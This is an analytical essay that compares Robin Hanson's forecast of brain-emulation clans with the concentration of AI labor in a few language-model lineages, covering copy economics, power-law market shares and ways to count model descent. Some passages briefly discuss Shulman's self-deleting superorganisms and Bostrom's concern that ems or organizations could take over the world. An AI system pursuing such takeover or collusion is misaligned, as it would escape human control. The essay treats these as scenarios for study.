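# Concentration of AI labor in a few base models, compared with the copy-clans forecast for brain emulations

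## Workers that can be copied: emulations and language models

Since the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson has studied what would happen to an economy whose workers were software, so that a firm that wanted a second good lawyer could copy the first. He had in mind brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, and he expected copies of a small number of people to do most of the work. Language models became the first copyable workers, and most of them descend from a small number of expensive training runs. Hanson's forecast is worth comparing with the present because the two kinds of worker have similar cost structures. They differ in many other ways, including that nobody has yet built an emulation of a human brain.

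### What a brain emulation would be

Hanson called a computer model of a particular person's brain an "upload" in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), but had settled on "em", short for emulation, by *The Age of Em* (2016). *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview he gave to io9 while writing that book, describes how an em would be made. A neuroscientist would scan one person's brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. For each type of brain cell, researchers would write a mathematical model of how the cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how its own state changes. They would then connect these cell models in the pattern found by the scan to form a model of that person's brain. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the full model should respond to any input as the person would.

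Making an em would not require understanding how thinking works. Hanson compared the job to what programmers call porting, which means moving old software to a new machine without rewriting it. An em would also know whatever the scanned person knew, so an em of a contract lawyer could start work as a contract lawyer as soon as it had some connection to the world.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between simulating a brain and emulating one. A simulation matches the original's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary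 never mentions. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

Human brain emulation is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to the individual connections between cells is about one cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The largest complete map of any brain is of a male fruit fly's, which Google Research announced in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*. A fly has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human. Emulation also requires knowing how the cells behave, and no one has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time.

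Forecasts differ mainly in tone. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimated that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish were three to eight years away and a human one "likely a few decades". The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes mapping every connection in a human brain as far beyond what is technically or economically feasible at present. Stanford plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from about 14,000 hours of imaging, which it hopes to collect from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Scanners that work from outside the skull cannot pick out single neurons, so even if the project succeeds completely, the twin would presumably be a simulation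 in the sense above, not an emulation.

### Making and copying a language model

A language model is trained on text, which software first cuts into tokens. These are short words or pieces of longer ones, and in English a token averages about three quarters of a word. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next token from the ones before it. The weights start out random, and so do the predictions. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next a little more likely. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. Pretraining takes a great many specialized chips running for weeks or months.

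Initial training produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own attempts, and tasks such as programming or mathematics where a computer can check the result. This later training can turn one base model into several different models. A company may make both a general assistant and a coding specialist, and if the weights are public, outsiders may adapt the model for uses the company never considered. All of these models, with all their running copies, make up a lineage.

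A trained language model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can load it on suitable chips and get a worker with everything the model learned in training, without schooling or apprenticeship. Hanson pictured each em on its own hardware, whereas a server holding one set of weights usually handles many conversations at once. A copy of a language model is therefore best thought of as one running instance, with its own instructions and its own record of the task so far.

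Many of these copies now work as agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads the task, issues a command such as searching a file or running a program, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or gives up. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that all ran an early version of the same Anthropic model. Their job was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, 47 results already proved in an earlier attempt, a shared database, and little else. One agent led and the other 999 helped. The agents claimed tasks in the database, left notes for one another, and finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them.

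That experiment also suggests that computing hardware limits the number of copies. When the team tried running the agents on one shared machine, problems began at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The team solved this by adding machines, without having to train a second model or find 900 more mathematicians. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has worked at this scale. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reported in October 2026 on a run over data from millions of mouse brain cells.

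Running copies of a language model requires the file that holds its parameters. Anyone can download that file for an open-weight model. For a closed-weight model, only the owner and its partners have the file, and they sell access to the model. Several firms can therefore compete on price to rent out copies of the same open-weight model, whereas the owner of a closed one decides how many copies run and what they cost.

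### What copying does to the cost of labor

In an ordinary labor market, the thousandth lawyer costs about as much to raise and train as the first. In a 1994 article, Hanson imagines a market where that is no longer true because a contract lawyer has become an upload and does not much care whether there are more of her. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and she keeps agreeing as long as the wage for contract law stays above that minimum. Even a few uploads who reason this way would push the wage of every contract lawyer down to roughly the least that any one of them will accept. The number of lawyers would rise, but many of the old lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one woman.

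Hanson acknowledged some limits on the use of copies. Markets take time to absorb new workers, every job requires some learning on the spot, and a large family of copies may think too much alike for creative work. The main driver of concentration is still the difference in cost between the first worker and the next, which four terms from economics describe.

Take an invented bookkeeper who exists as software. Making her costs $10 million, whether the money goes on scanning a brain or on training a model. Running one copy costs $1 an hour in hardware and energy. The $10 million is a fixed cost: somebody pays it once, however many copies run. The $1 is the marginal cost, the cost of one more hour of her work. Suppose each copy works 2,000 hours and the owner wants the money back within the year. Then

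average cost per hour = $1 + $10,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × number of copies).

That comes to $5,001 an hour with a single copy, more than anyone would pay for bookkeeping. It falls to $51 with a hundred copies and to $1.50 with ten thousand.

A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker going. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses the term in its usual human sense, the bare minimum needed to sustain life. The software bookkeeper's subsistence wage is $1 an hour, far below what a human could live on in most places. Rent is income above what it takes to keep a worker or supplier in the market. If nobody else has a bookkeeper as good, the owner might run ten thousand copies and charge $4 an hour for each. Of that, $1 pays for running the copy, 50 cents repays the cost of making the bookkeeper, and the remaining $2.50 is rent, which adds up to $50 million over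 the year across all the copies.

An investor will spend the $10 million only if they expect the bookkeeper to earn at least $1.50 an hour. Once the money is spent, any price above $1 is better than switching the copies off. Two owners with equally good bookkeepers could therefore bid each other down towards $1 and both fail to recover what they spent. An investor who foresees this may decide not to be the second. Hanson allowed for this in the io9 interview. He expected the wage in each kind of job to fall until it covered only the renting and running of the hardware, each copy's share of the training bill, and a premium just large enough to bring a second capable em into the same line of work. Whether copyable labor ends up cheap or stays profitable for its owners depends largely on the size of that premium.

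Language models are already cheaper than people for some tasks. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that an hour of debugging, for which a software engineer is paid $50 to $100, would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, if the model could do the same job. The GPT-5 figure is based on the prices customers paid, not OpenAI's marginal cost, so it can be used to estimate what a buyer saves but not how much of the price was rent.

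### Counting AI labor and its suppliers

Labor of this kind is now large enough to measure. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, can count usage across them. Agents accounted for 79% of the tokens that went through it in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). OpenRouter classifies customers' access keys by the number of tool calls, the number of turns in a conversation, and the time between requests. These measures don't show how much human supervision there is, so a person may be closely watching the work done through a key classified as an agent's.

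The 79% figure overstates how much of the work agents do. An agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so 99% of the tokens in agents' traffic in October were input, much of it material the model had already read. In November, agents accounted for only 21% of requests but 54% of spending. Spending is probably the best of the three measures, since it at least reflects what customers thought the work was worth. The sample is also skewed, because OpenRouter serves developers and companies, and its figures exclude people who chat with a model in its maker's own app.

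Converting tokens into numbers of workers is harder still. Epoch AI tried two methods a year ago. The first assumed that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, which put a day's work at between 800,000 and 8 million tokens. Combining the two and assuming around 19 trillion tokens a day, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, on the tasks its models could do. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to 300 million, which is so wide that the estimate mostly shows how loosely tokens correspond to amounts of work.

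Economists often measure concentration by the effective number of suppliers, because a market can have many suppliers and still have very little competition. They square each supplier's market share, add the squares, and divide one by the total. Two equal suppliers give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or 2. Shares of 80% and 20% give 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. Splitting the smaller supplier into twenty with 1% each brings the count to 21, but raises the effective number only to just under 1.6.

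Anyone using the formula has to choose whether to measure shares in tokens or dollars, for example, and what to count as a supplier. Tokens and dollars can give quite different answers, as the OpenRouter figures show. Two companies with equal sales have an effective number of 2, but if both built their products on the same open-weight base model, counting by lineage gives 1.

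## What the emulation forecast said about concentration

In *The Future of Inequality*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson predicted trillions or more brain emulations ("ems"), most of them copies of a few hundred people. All the copies of one person make up a clan. He expected a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms dominate each product category today, and most ems to live in a handful of cities. But he thought that probably no single clan, firm, city or nation would hold more than a third of the relevant total. He concluded that in so large a world, even great concentration is consistent with robust competition.

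If 300 people supplied a trillion ems, the average clan would have more than three billion members. *The Age of Em* allows for somewhat more clans. In Hanson's summary of the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gave a range of a few hundred to perhaps a thousand clans and reported that Hanson thought this would provide all the variety the em economy needed.

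Hanson argued in some detail that a few hundred clans would supply most labor. He gave no calculation for the one-third ceiling, so it needs more testing.

### Why so few people

An employer who can copy any worker has little reason to copy anyone but the best. In an example from Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), Google fills a thousand programming jobs with copies of one very smart and very hard-working person.

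In *Boost For Being Best*, a later post on the same blog, Hanson estimated how good such a person would be. If ability at a task follows a bell curve and employers can choose from ten billion people, the best will on average be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. The second best will be about 0.147 standard deviations behind, and the third best another 0.075 behind that. Hanson converted these distances into productivity using the spread of wages, which implies that each standard deviation raises a person's productivity by roughly a quarter. By this estimate, the best person is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best and 5% more than the third.

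A fourfold lead over the median shuts almost everyone out of the market, but better training or a slightly different task could reverse a 3% lead over the runner-up. Hanson thought the true gap was probably larger, because many of the ten billion would be the wrong age to scan and because real abilities often have more extreme outliers than a bell curve allows. Still, we can't predict from selection alone whether there would be 30 clans or 3,000. That depends on how many kinds of job there are and how often the same person is the best at several of them.

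Familiarity might favor a small number of clans. Hanson suggested that ems would rather deal with types they had known all their lives than with strangers, as foragers did in their small bands. In his book, the leading clans each go by one name, such as "John", know one another very well and discriminate against less common clans. A clan with more copies would be more familiar, and so would get more work and make more copies. The same preference could keep out a newcomer who was slightly better at the job. This is probably the weakest of Hanson's reasons, because it rests mainly on an analogy with foragers. But it suggests a figure in the hundreds more directly than his other reasons do, because anyone can know only a limited number of people well.

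His other reason is that a clan makes sense as a unit of reputation and governance. If one John does careless work, customers will think worse of every John. In an earlier post at Overcoming Bias, Hanson had looked at how such shared fortunes affect the size of groups. People who share a surname mostly succeed or fail separately, so in a large family good and bad luck cancel out and the family grows at close to the average rate. A firm with as many people can double in size or go bankrupt, which affects all of them at once. Groups whose members share their luck therefore end up far more unequal in size than families do. Hanson expected clans to behave like firms in this respect.

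### How large the largest clan would be

Hanson used power laws to describe how unequal groups are. A power law's tail power measures how quickly groups become rarer as they get larger. Doubling the size halves the number of groups at least that large if the tail power is one, and cuts it to a quarter if the tail power is two. With a low tail power, very large groups are therefore relatively common and hold more of the total.

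The tail power also gives each group's share. A group's rank is just the number of groups at least as large as it is, counting itself, so if the tail power is *a*,

size is proportional to 1 ÷ rank^(1/*a*).

If 300 clans have a tail power of one, a pattern known as Zipf's law, the second clan is half as large as the first, the third is a third as large, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/300 is about 6.28, so the largest clan has 1 ÷ 6.28, or 16%, of all ems. The squared shares add up to about 0.042, which makes the effective number of clans 24. With a tail power of one half, size falls with the square of rank, so the second clan is a quarter as large as the first and the third is a ninth as large. The sum is then only about 1.64, and the largest clan has 61% of all ems.

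| Tail power | Where Hanson finds it | Largest of 300 clans | Ten largest together | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Surnames | 3% | 15% | 176 |
| 1 | Cities, firms and nations | 16% | 47% | 24 |
| 0.73 | (no example) | about a third | 73% | 7 |
| 0.5 | Brands within a product category | 61% | 94% | 2.5 |

Hanson's ceiling thus requires a tail power of roughly 0.73 or more. This threshold changes little with the number of clans. It is 0.72 with 1,000 clans and would be about 0.71 with an unlimited number.

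Cities, firms and nations would easily pass this test, but brands would not, which is awkward because Hanson used brands as his model for how clans would divide up an occupation. In data on 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, he reported that most categories had a tail power below one, and he took one half as typical. He also noted that the largest share in the data was 75%, so even these markets were not winner-take-all. If all em labor were one such market, the largest clan would have nearly twice the share his ceiling allows.

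The two claims can still be consistent, because the ceiling applies to the whole economy and the brand comparison to single occupations. Suppose there are ten occupations of equal size, and the leading clan in each does 61% of the work. If ten different clans lead, each gets about 6% of all work from the occupation it leads. If one clan leads in six of the ten, it gets 37%, which is above the ceiling. Hanson explained the sizes of today's firms in a similar way: a firm may dominate one product but do worse when it tries to handle too many. Whether any clan could exceed a third therefore depends mostly on whether one person can be the best choice for many different jobs.

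The brand data are also a less reliable guide than Hanson's summary suggests. They appear to be the data Kohli and Sah analyzed in *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares* (2006). The food data cover one urban market in the southwestern United States, while the sporting goods data cover the whole country. No category had more than 37 brands, some had only four, and the data exclude brands with less than 1% of sales. A firm can own several brands, so its share may be larger than that of any one of them.

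Kohli and Sah fitted a formula that adds an extra term to each brand's rank before raising the result to a power. This term can greatly flatten the top of the distribution. In one food category with 16 brands, the fitted exponent is 4.52, which corresponds to a tail power of about 0.22. A plain power law with that exponent would give the leading brand about 95% of the market, but the fit with the extra term gives it about 20%. A tail power below one from this formula is therefore poor evidence that a few brands hold most of the market. The data do show that several brands usually survive alongside the leader, which is the part of the comparison that Hanson's ceiling depends on.

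He also argued that shares at the very top should shrink over time. In *Future Wealth Inequity*, he observed that the richest person alive had about $75 billion, or 0.04% of the world's wealth, and that wealth had a tail power of about 1.4. If some ems lived indefinitely and kept reinvesting, he expected the tail power to fall to about one, and the richest might then hold 4%. But with a tail power of one, the richest person's share shrinks as the population grows. The same would apply to firms and cities.

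This dilution works for clans only if the number of clans grows. Making another billion copies of the same 300 people adds to the population but not to the number of clans. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, forecasts that the top few clans will slowly gain a larger share of both jobs and capital during the em era. Luck would make some clans richer, engineers would find small improvements to particular minds, and employers would learn which clans were best at which jobs. The ceiling is probably best read as a guess about the early and middle parts of that era.

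### Whether copies would act as a unit

Copies of one person have a reason to compete with each other, since they can all do the same work. If each copy of the invented bookkeeper negotiated for herself, the copies would bid their wage down to the $1 an hour it costs to run one, and nobody would recover the cost of making her. A commenter at Overcoming Bias raised this problem with Hanson, pointing out that a contract within a clan is not self-enforcing.

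Hanson answered that selection would favor clans that coordinate on wages. Clans that failed to do so would not cover their fixed costs, such as training and marketing, and would drop out of the market. The surviving clans would be united, and the best of them could also earn a modest wage premium. This seems right, but it assumes that at least some clans can find a way to stay united.

The most plausible way for a clan to keep its wage above $1 is to control how many copies run. This can work even if the copies feel no special loyalty to each other. Hanson pointed out in *Shulman On Superorgs* that an em can agree to the terms of its life before anyone creates it, including when that life will end. Courts could then enforce the agreement like any other contract. He also expected most ems to guard closely against theft of the files that hold their minds.

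In Hanson's book, ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins, and clans serve as units of finance, legal liability, politics and wage bargaining. When a reader suggested that copying would create a powerful new form of altruism, Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that there would be more altruism, but perhaps not "far more" in the median clan. Another reader expected clans to become self-sufficient because they could rely so completely on their own members, but admitted that this would probably be a terrible decision given the gains from specialization.

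The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that clans would govern themselves. He argued in Econlib (2016) that Hanson greatly overstated the difference between ems and AI in general. In a later post there, he described ems as "robot-like" workers who would identify with their human owners' interests, belong to their owners' teams and own nothing. Hanson replied that most of his predictions would hold even if Caplan's main criticisms were correct.

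Hanson's reply is convincing about the number of clans, because an owner would still want copies of the best workers, however docile they were. It is less convincing about the role he gave clans in finance and politics. If owners control the copies, fifty competing firms might all use copies of the same person, or one firm might own the fifty leading clans. Counting clans would make the first market look like a monopoly and the second look competitive, when the reverse would be closer to the truth.

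Another of Hanson's readers objected to counting ems at all. The reader argued that a clan would be like a function in a computer program, which other software calls when needed and deletes afterwards, so there would be no lasting individuals to count. This is a serious problem for a census of ems, but less of one for a measure of concentration, which can be based on hours worked or wages paid, grouped according to whose brain the software came from.

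### Why the best clan would not do everything

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) makes the main case against a stable balance among many clans. It describes groups of copies so committed to a common purpose that each copy would accept deletion to serve it. Such a group could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, run that copy for an hour, delete it and start again from the saved version. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on short tasks. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the version that learned best, and repeat the process from there. Some of its discoveries would work only on that particular mind, so rivals could not just use them and the group's lead would grow.

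Competition would then widen the lead. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a lineage that is 3% more productive can offer $1.03 for an hour of computing that is worth $1 to everyone else. Its rivals must match the price and run at a loss, or stop running. Shulman thought superorganisms "of one sort or another" could eventually make up most of the em population. He did not predict that a single one would, but he thought superorganisms would make a single world authority easier to form.

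Hanson first replied that most of the gains Shulman described need only property rights, contracts and trade, which are easier to achieve than shared values among millions of minds. Evolution and human organizations have both produced close agreement on values in small groups, such as teams, but much less in large ones. His second reply, which bears more directly on market shares, was that copies doing different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned back into one mind. A lineage that keeps returning to a single all-purpose version would have to choose the copy that is best on average, which "may be much worse at each task than the best em for that task."

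This second reply is the strongest support for the one-third ceiling, since it gives a reason why different clans would lead in different occupations. Its strength depends on how widely one person's talents extend. Hanson accepted that training has a natural scale, and that all the workers across some range of tasks would be copies of one intensively trained em. There is room for hundreds of clans if that range covers only tax accounting, but there may be room for only a few if it covers all office work. His book gives some support to the wider range, because in its scenario later scans are taken from young people, who can learn more kinds of work than people already at the peak of their careers.

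Runners-up could also survive within an occupation. Hanson expected em teams to combine different styles of thinking, which gives an employer a reason to hire from several clans even when one is slightly better. Caplan worried that an economy built on a few originals would have very similar innovators and might therefore innovate less than Hanson supposed. If he was right, employers would have good reason to pay extra for an unusual mind. An employer that depends on one clan also has little power to bargain over wages, so it may be worth keeping a second clan in business. Neither consideration provides an estimate of how much work the runners-up would keep, but together they make complete dominance by a 3% better clan seem unlikely.

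### Bostrom and the stability of a multipolar world

A chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers multipolar scenarios, in which several advanced agents or groups hold comparable power after machine intelligence arrives. The economics is close to Hanson's, with wages falling to about the cost of running a copy. Hanson described competition among ems as a lasting feature of their era, but Bostrom asked whether it would instead give way to a singleton, a world order with one decision-making authority at the top.

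Bostrom considered several ways a multipolar world might later turn into a singleton. One group might gain a decisive lead from a further technological advance, rival powers might unite by treaty, or organizations might grow much larger than they can today. For the last possibility, he drew on Shulman's superorganisms. Firms now lose some of the benefits of size because employees have their own aims and managers must spend money to supervise them. An organization staffed by copies with the same goals would avoid much of that expense. Hanson thought this might make organizations somewhat larger, but saw no reason for the growth to continue until one of them covered the world.

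According to Shulman, Bostrom had warned earlier that ems with objectionable values might take over the world, and that unrestrained competition among ems might eliminate much of what humans value, including happiness and humor. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would worsen the danger of a takeover but make the losses from competition less likely.

A ceiling on market share can't settle the disagreement between Hanson and Bostrom, because clans below the ceiling might still act together. With 300 clans and a tail power of one, no clan has more than 16% of the labor, and most economists would call the market competitive. But an agreement among the ten largest clans would cover 47% of the labor.

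## What corresponds to a clan among AI models

Hanson's clans are easy to count because each brain emulation is copied from a single scanned brain. In his forecast, clans have several roles, such as setting wages and being held responsible for careless work. With language models, these roles are split between different units, so a market can have ten suppliers by one count and two by another.

### Five candidates

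Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, introduced a model for long legal tasks in its August 2026 *Tenet Research Preview*. It made the model, Tenet, by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. When a lawyer has Tenet review a contract, at least five things could count as the supplier of the work.

The running copy is the instance reading that contract. The released model is Tenet, one set of weights offered under one name, with any safeguards the seller has added. The lineage is everything descended from Kimi K3's base model, including Tenet and all its copies. The company could be Harvey, which sells the legal model, or Moonshot, which made the base. The product is the software the law firm pays for, and it need not depend on any one model.

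Running copies are no use for counting suppliers, because their number changes with demand from minute to minute, and ten million copies of Tenet would still be one model. The number of copies can still help to show how large a supplier is. One of Hanson's readers compared clans to functions in a program, and the comparison fits language models fairly well.

Products are not much better as a counterpart to clans, because the models behind them can change while the name stays the same. According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey spent years passing customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its in-house model, Tenet, is built on a Chinese base model, even though OpenAI is one of Harvey's investors.

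### What makes two models related

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) counts two models as related if both inherit weights from a common ancestor. Descendants include models made by training the ancestor further, pruning it (removing some of the weights) or quantizing it (storing the weights less precisely). Distillation, in which a model starts from random weights and learns to imitate another model's outputs, does not make the two related, however good the imitation. This distinction resembles the earlier one between emulating a brain and simulating it, and the distilled model corresponds to the model trained on a diary.

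A lineage, then, is a base model, every model that inherits its weights, and all their running copies.

Descent in this sense leaves evidence in the weights. Thakur and Khoury removed a pattern that training produces in all networks of a common design and compared what was left. In a controlled test on language models of about 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, their score perfectly separated 21 pairs of ancestor and descendant from 24 unrelated pairs, three of which involved distilled models. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven that other developers had trained independently. The method needs both models' weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed-weight models.

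*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents a lineage as a tree, with a pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps such trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Of the base model's 18 children, 13 were quantized versions of it, and only two had descendants of their own. A count of published models would therefore greatly exaggerate their variety.

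Some models don't fit in a tree because their makers merged several others, for example by averaging their weights. If the parents share a base, the merged model stays in the same lineage. If they don't, Thakur and Khoury's term "partial lineage" seems right, and a census could divide the model's work between the lineages. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with multiple sources by identifying a small set of likely ancestors at a chosen level of confidence. Em clans have no equivalent because nobody in Hanson's scenario merges emulations of different people.

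### Many hosts for one set of weights

Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to supply the missing hardware. On July 27, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 on the gateway OpenRouter, most of them at the same price. All seven would share any flaw in the weights because they were running the same model.

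OpenRouter calls each combination of a model and a provider an "endpoint". The number of providers on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 over the year to November 2026, and many existing providers began serving additional models. More endpoints may mean more competition to run a model, but not necessarily more lineages.

Even the seven hosts may not be fully independent of one another. If a business sells access to models, and it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, K3's license requires it to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot therefore keeps some influence over K3's large hosts, even though anyone can download the model.

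### A coding model on another company's base

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reported that Cursor did not at first disclose that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) and said that Cursor had used K2.5 through a hosting company under a commercial agreement. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose K2.5 because it did well on tests of coding knowledge, tracking a program's state, and predicting Cursor's own code, and because it was practical to run.

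Cursor did much of the training itself. One of its employees said the base accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining. The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same K2.5 weights, and *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reported that 85% of its total compute went to Cursor's own training. Both versions descend from K2.5, but it is less clear how much they still behave like it. The share of compute doesn't measure this, because a small amount of training can change some behaviors while a large amount leaves others unchanged.

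Cursor's report has some indirect evidence that the starting point matters. Its researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens what worked. The versions that predicted code better beforehand also earned higher rewards afterwards. So the later training did not eliminate differences in ability, though the experiment did not test whether particular mistakes survive.

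Composer also shows why a model's brand is a poor guide to its descent. In June 2026, Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台* (2026) reported that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division were pretraining Cursor's next model from scratch, without Kimi, on more than 100,000 chips. They planned to offer it in both Cursor and SpaceX's own coding product. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The purchase did not change Composer 2.5's descent, but Cursor's next model would have a different one because of the new training run.

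### Training on a rival's outputs

In September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of using distillation on a wide scale to improve its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The accusation comes from a competitor. Even if it is correct, Moonshot's models would still be a separate lineage, because their weights did not come from OpenAI, and Moonshot would still be a separate company with its own prices. But its models might have learned some of the characteristic mistakes of OpenAI's models along with their skills.

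Successive models from one developer can make it hard to predict behavior from lineage. If Moonshot pretrained K3 from scratch, Composer 2 and Tenet belong to different lineages, even though the same people probably used much of the same data and many of the same methods for both base models. Counting lineages can therefore overstate how different the available models are.

The count is still informative, because shared weights seem to carry fine details of behavior. *Stemma* (2026) discusses tests that give two models borderline inputs, where a small change would tip the answer, and check whether they respond alike. Models derived from one another often do, and are more likely to than independently trained models. Because the inputs are chosen to reveal kinship, the results don't show how alike related models are on ordinary work.

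### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The two belong to one company and one lineage, but they are separate released models, and the difference matters for some purposes. In the previous version, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

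One name can also cover two models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Fable 5 launched in June, queries on some topics went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A customer who wants to know what Fable can do should test it as sold, with its safeguards. Someone worried about a flaw in the weights should assume that Fable and Mythos share it, even if the safeguards hide it in one of them.

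### Companies for prices, lineages for behavior

These cases support counting companies for questions of price and ownership, because a company can raise a price, refuse a customer or sell itself to a rival. For questions of behavior, it makes more sense to count lineages, because a fault in a base model can reach every company that uses its weights.

For prices, the relevant companies are those that can independently set a price for what is being bought. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026) separates downloading a model from buying the service of running it. A law firm that wants to download Kimi K3 depends on Moonshot's terms, while one that only wants to use it can choose among several hosts. Thomas also compares revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic as measures of market share. He argues that when shares of the whole market can't be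 calculated from the data, defining the market, measuring shares and judging market power become a single analysis of competition.

Suppose ten brands of AI bookkeeper each do 10% of the work. Seven independent companies each built one brand on the same open-weight base model, A. An eighth company sells the other three brands, all built on its own closed-weight base model, B.

| Counted by | Number | Largest share | Effective number |
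|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Company | 8 | 30% | 6.25 |
| Lineage | 2 | 70% | 1.7 |

If B's owner doubles its prices, customers can go to seven other companies. But if base A has learned a tax rule wrongly and no company corrects it in later training, 70% of the bookkeeping could contain the same error, even though no company using A has more than 10% of the market.

The two counts can move in opposite directions. If B's owner buys one of the seven companies, its share rises to 40% and the effective number of companies falls to about 4.5. If it then rebuilds that company's product on B, the two lineages do 60% and 40% of the work, and their effective number rises to 1.9. The merger would weaken price competition but slightly increase diversity.

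The rule depends on knowing which models share a base. Laufer and colleagues' map relies on what developers disclose, and even a well-known company may leave out the base, as happened with Composer 2. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that a developer can use to check whether someone else's model was trained independently of its own, without access to the other model's weights. The tests use a record of the order in which the developer's own model was trained on its data. They are somewhat costly to run, and many developers would be reluctant to share such a record with an outside auditor. Any census of lineages will therefore depend partly on what companies choose to disclose about closed-weight models.

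### Where the comparison breaks down

Hanson's scenario needs no such rule, because a clan is both a set of similar workers and an organization that can act for them. Its members would be persons who might govern themselves. A model lineage has no government of this kind, and the owner of a closed-weight model decides how many copies run and when to retire them. Caplan pictures ems as docile property, which is close to the position of these models, so the difference between a clan and a lineage depends partly on what the law would let ems own.

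Open-weight lineages have no good equivalent in the forecast. Most of Hanson's ems would guard their files against theft, whereas Moonshot published its model's weights. It kept some control through the license, but Laufer and colleagues found that derived models tend to carry more permissive licenses than their parents, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. After a few generations, it may be hard to say that anyone governs the lineage.

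Em copies and AI copies also acquire experience differently. Members of an em clan would start with one person's memories and then lead separate lives, so two lawyers from the same clan might have quite different judgment after ten years at different firms. Two copies of Tenet start each task from the same weights and differ mainly in their instructions and documents. What a copy learns on the job is lost unless someone saves it in notes or uses it for further training. Language models are thus normally run in something like the way Shulman imagined for superorganisms, with each copy starting afresh from a saved version.

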